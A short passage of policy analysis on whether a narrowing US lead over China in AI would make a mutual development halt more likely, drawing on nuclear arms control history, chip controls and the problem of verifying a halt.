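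A narrower lead might also make the United States more willing to agree, because it would have less to lose from a mutual halt and a smaller chance of winning the race. Nuclear history gives this some support. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 when it had no atomic bomb, and the two countries signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. But those limits were fixed in advance and each side checked them with its own satellites, so neither had to give the other a veto over its program.

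Washington's recent behaviour suggests the opposite. Its officials have treated China's progress as a reason to tighten chip controls, and the latest controls may widen the lead again. A small lead could also seem worth fighting for if governments believe that AI will soon speed up its own development, because, as Patell and Guest note, a slight advantage might then grow into a very large one. Two nearly level countries would each have a chance of building such AI first, and each would have to worry that the other could win the race by cheating undetected for a few weeks during a halt.
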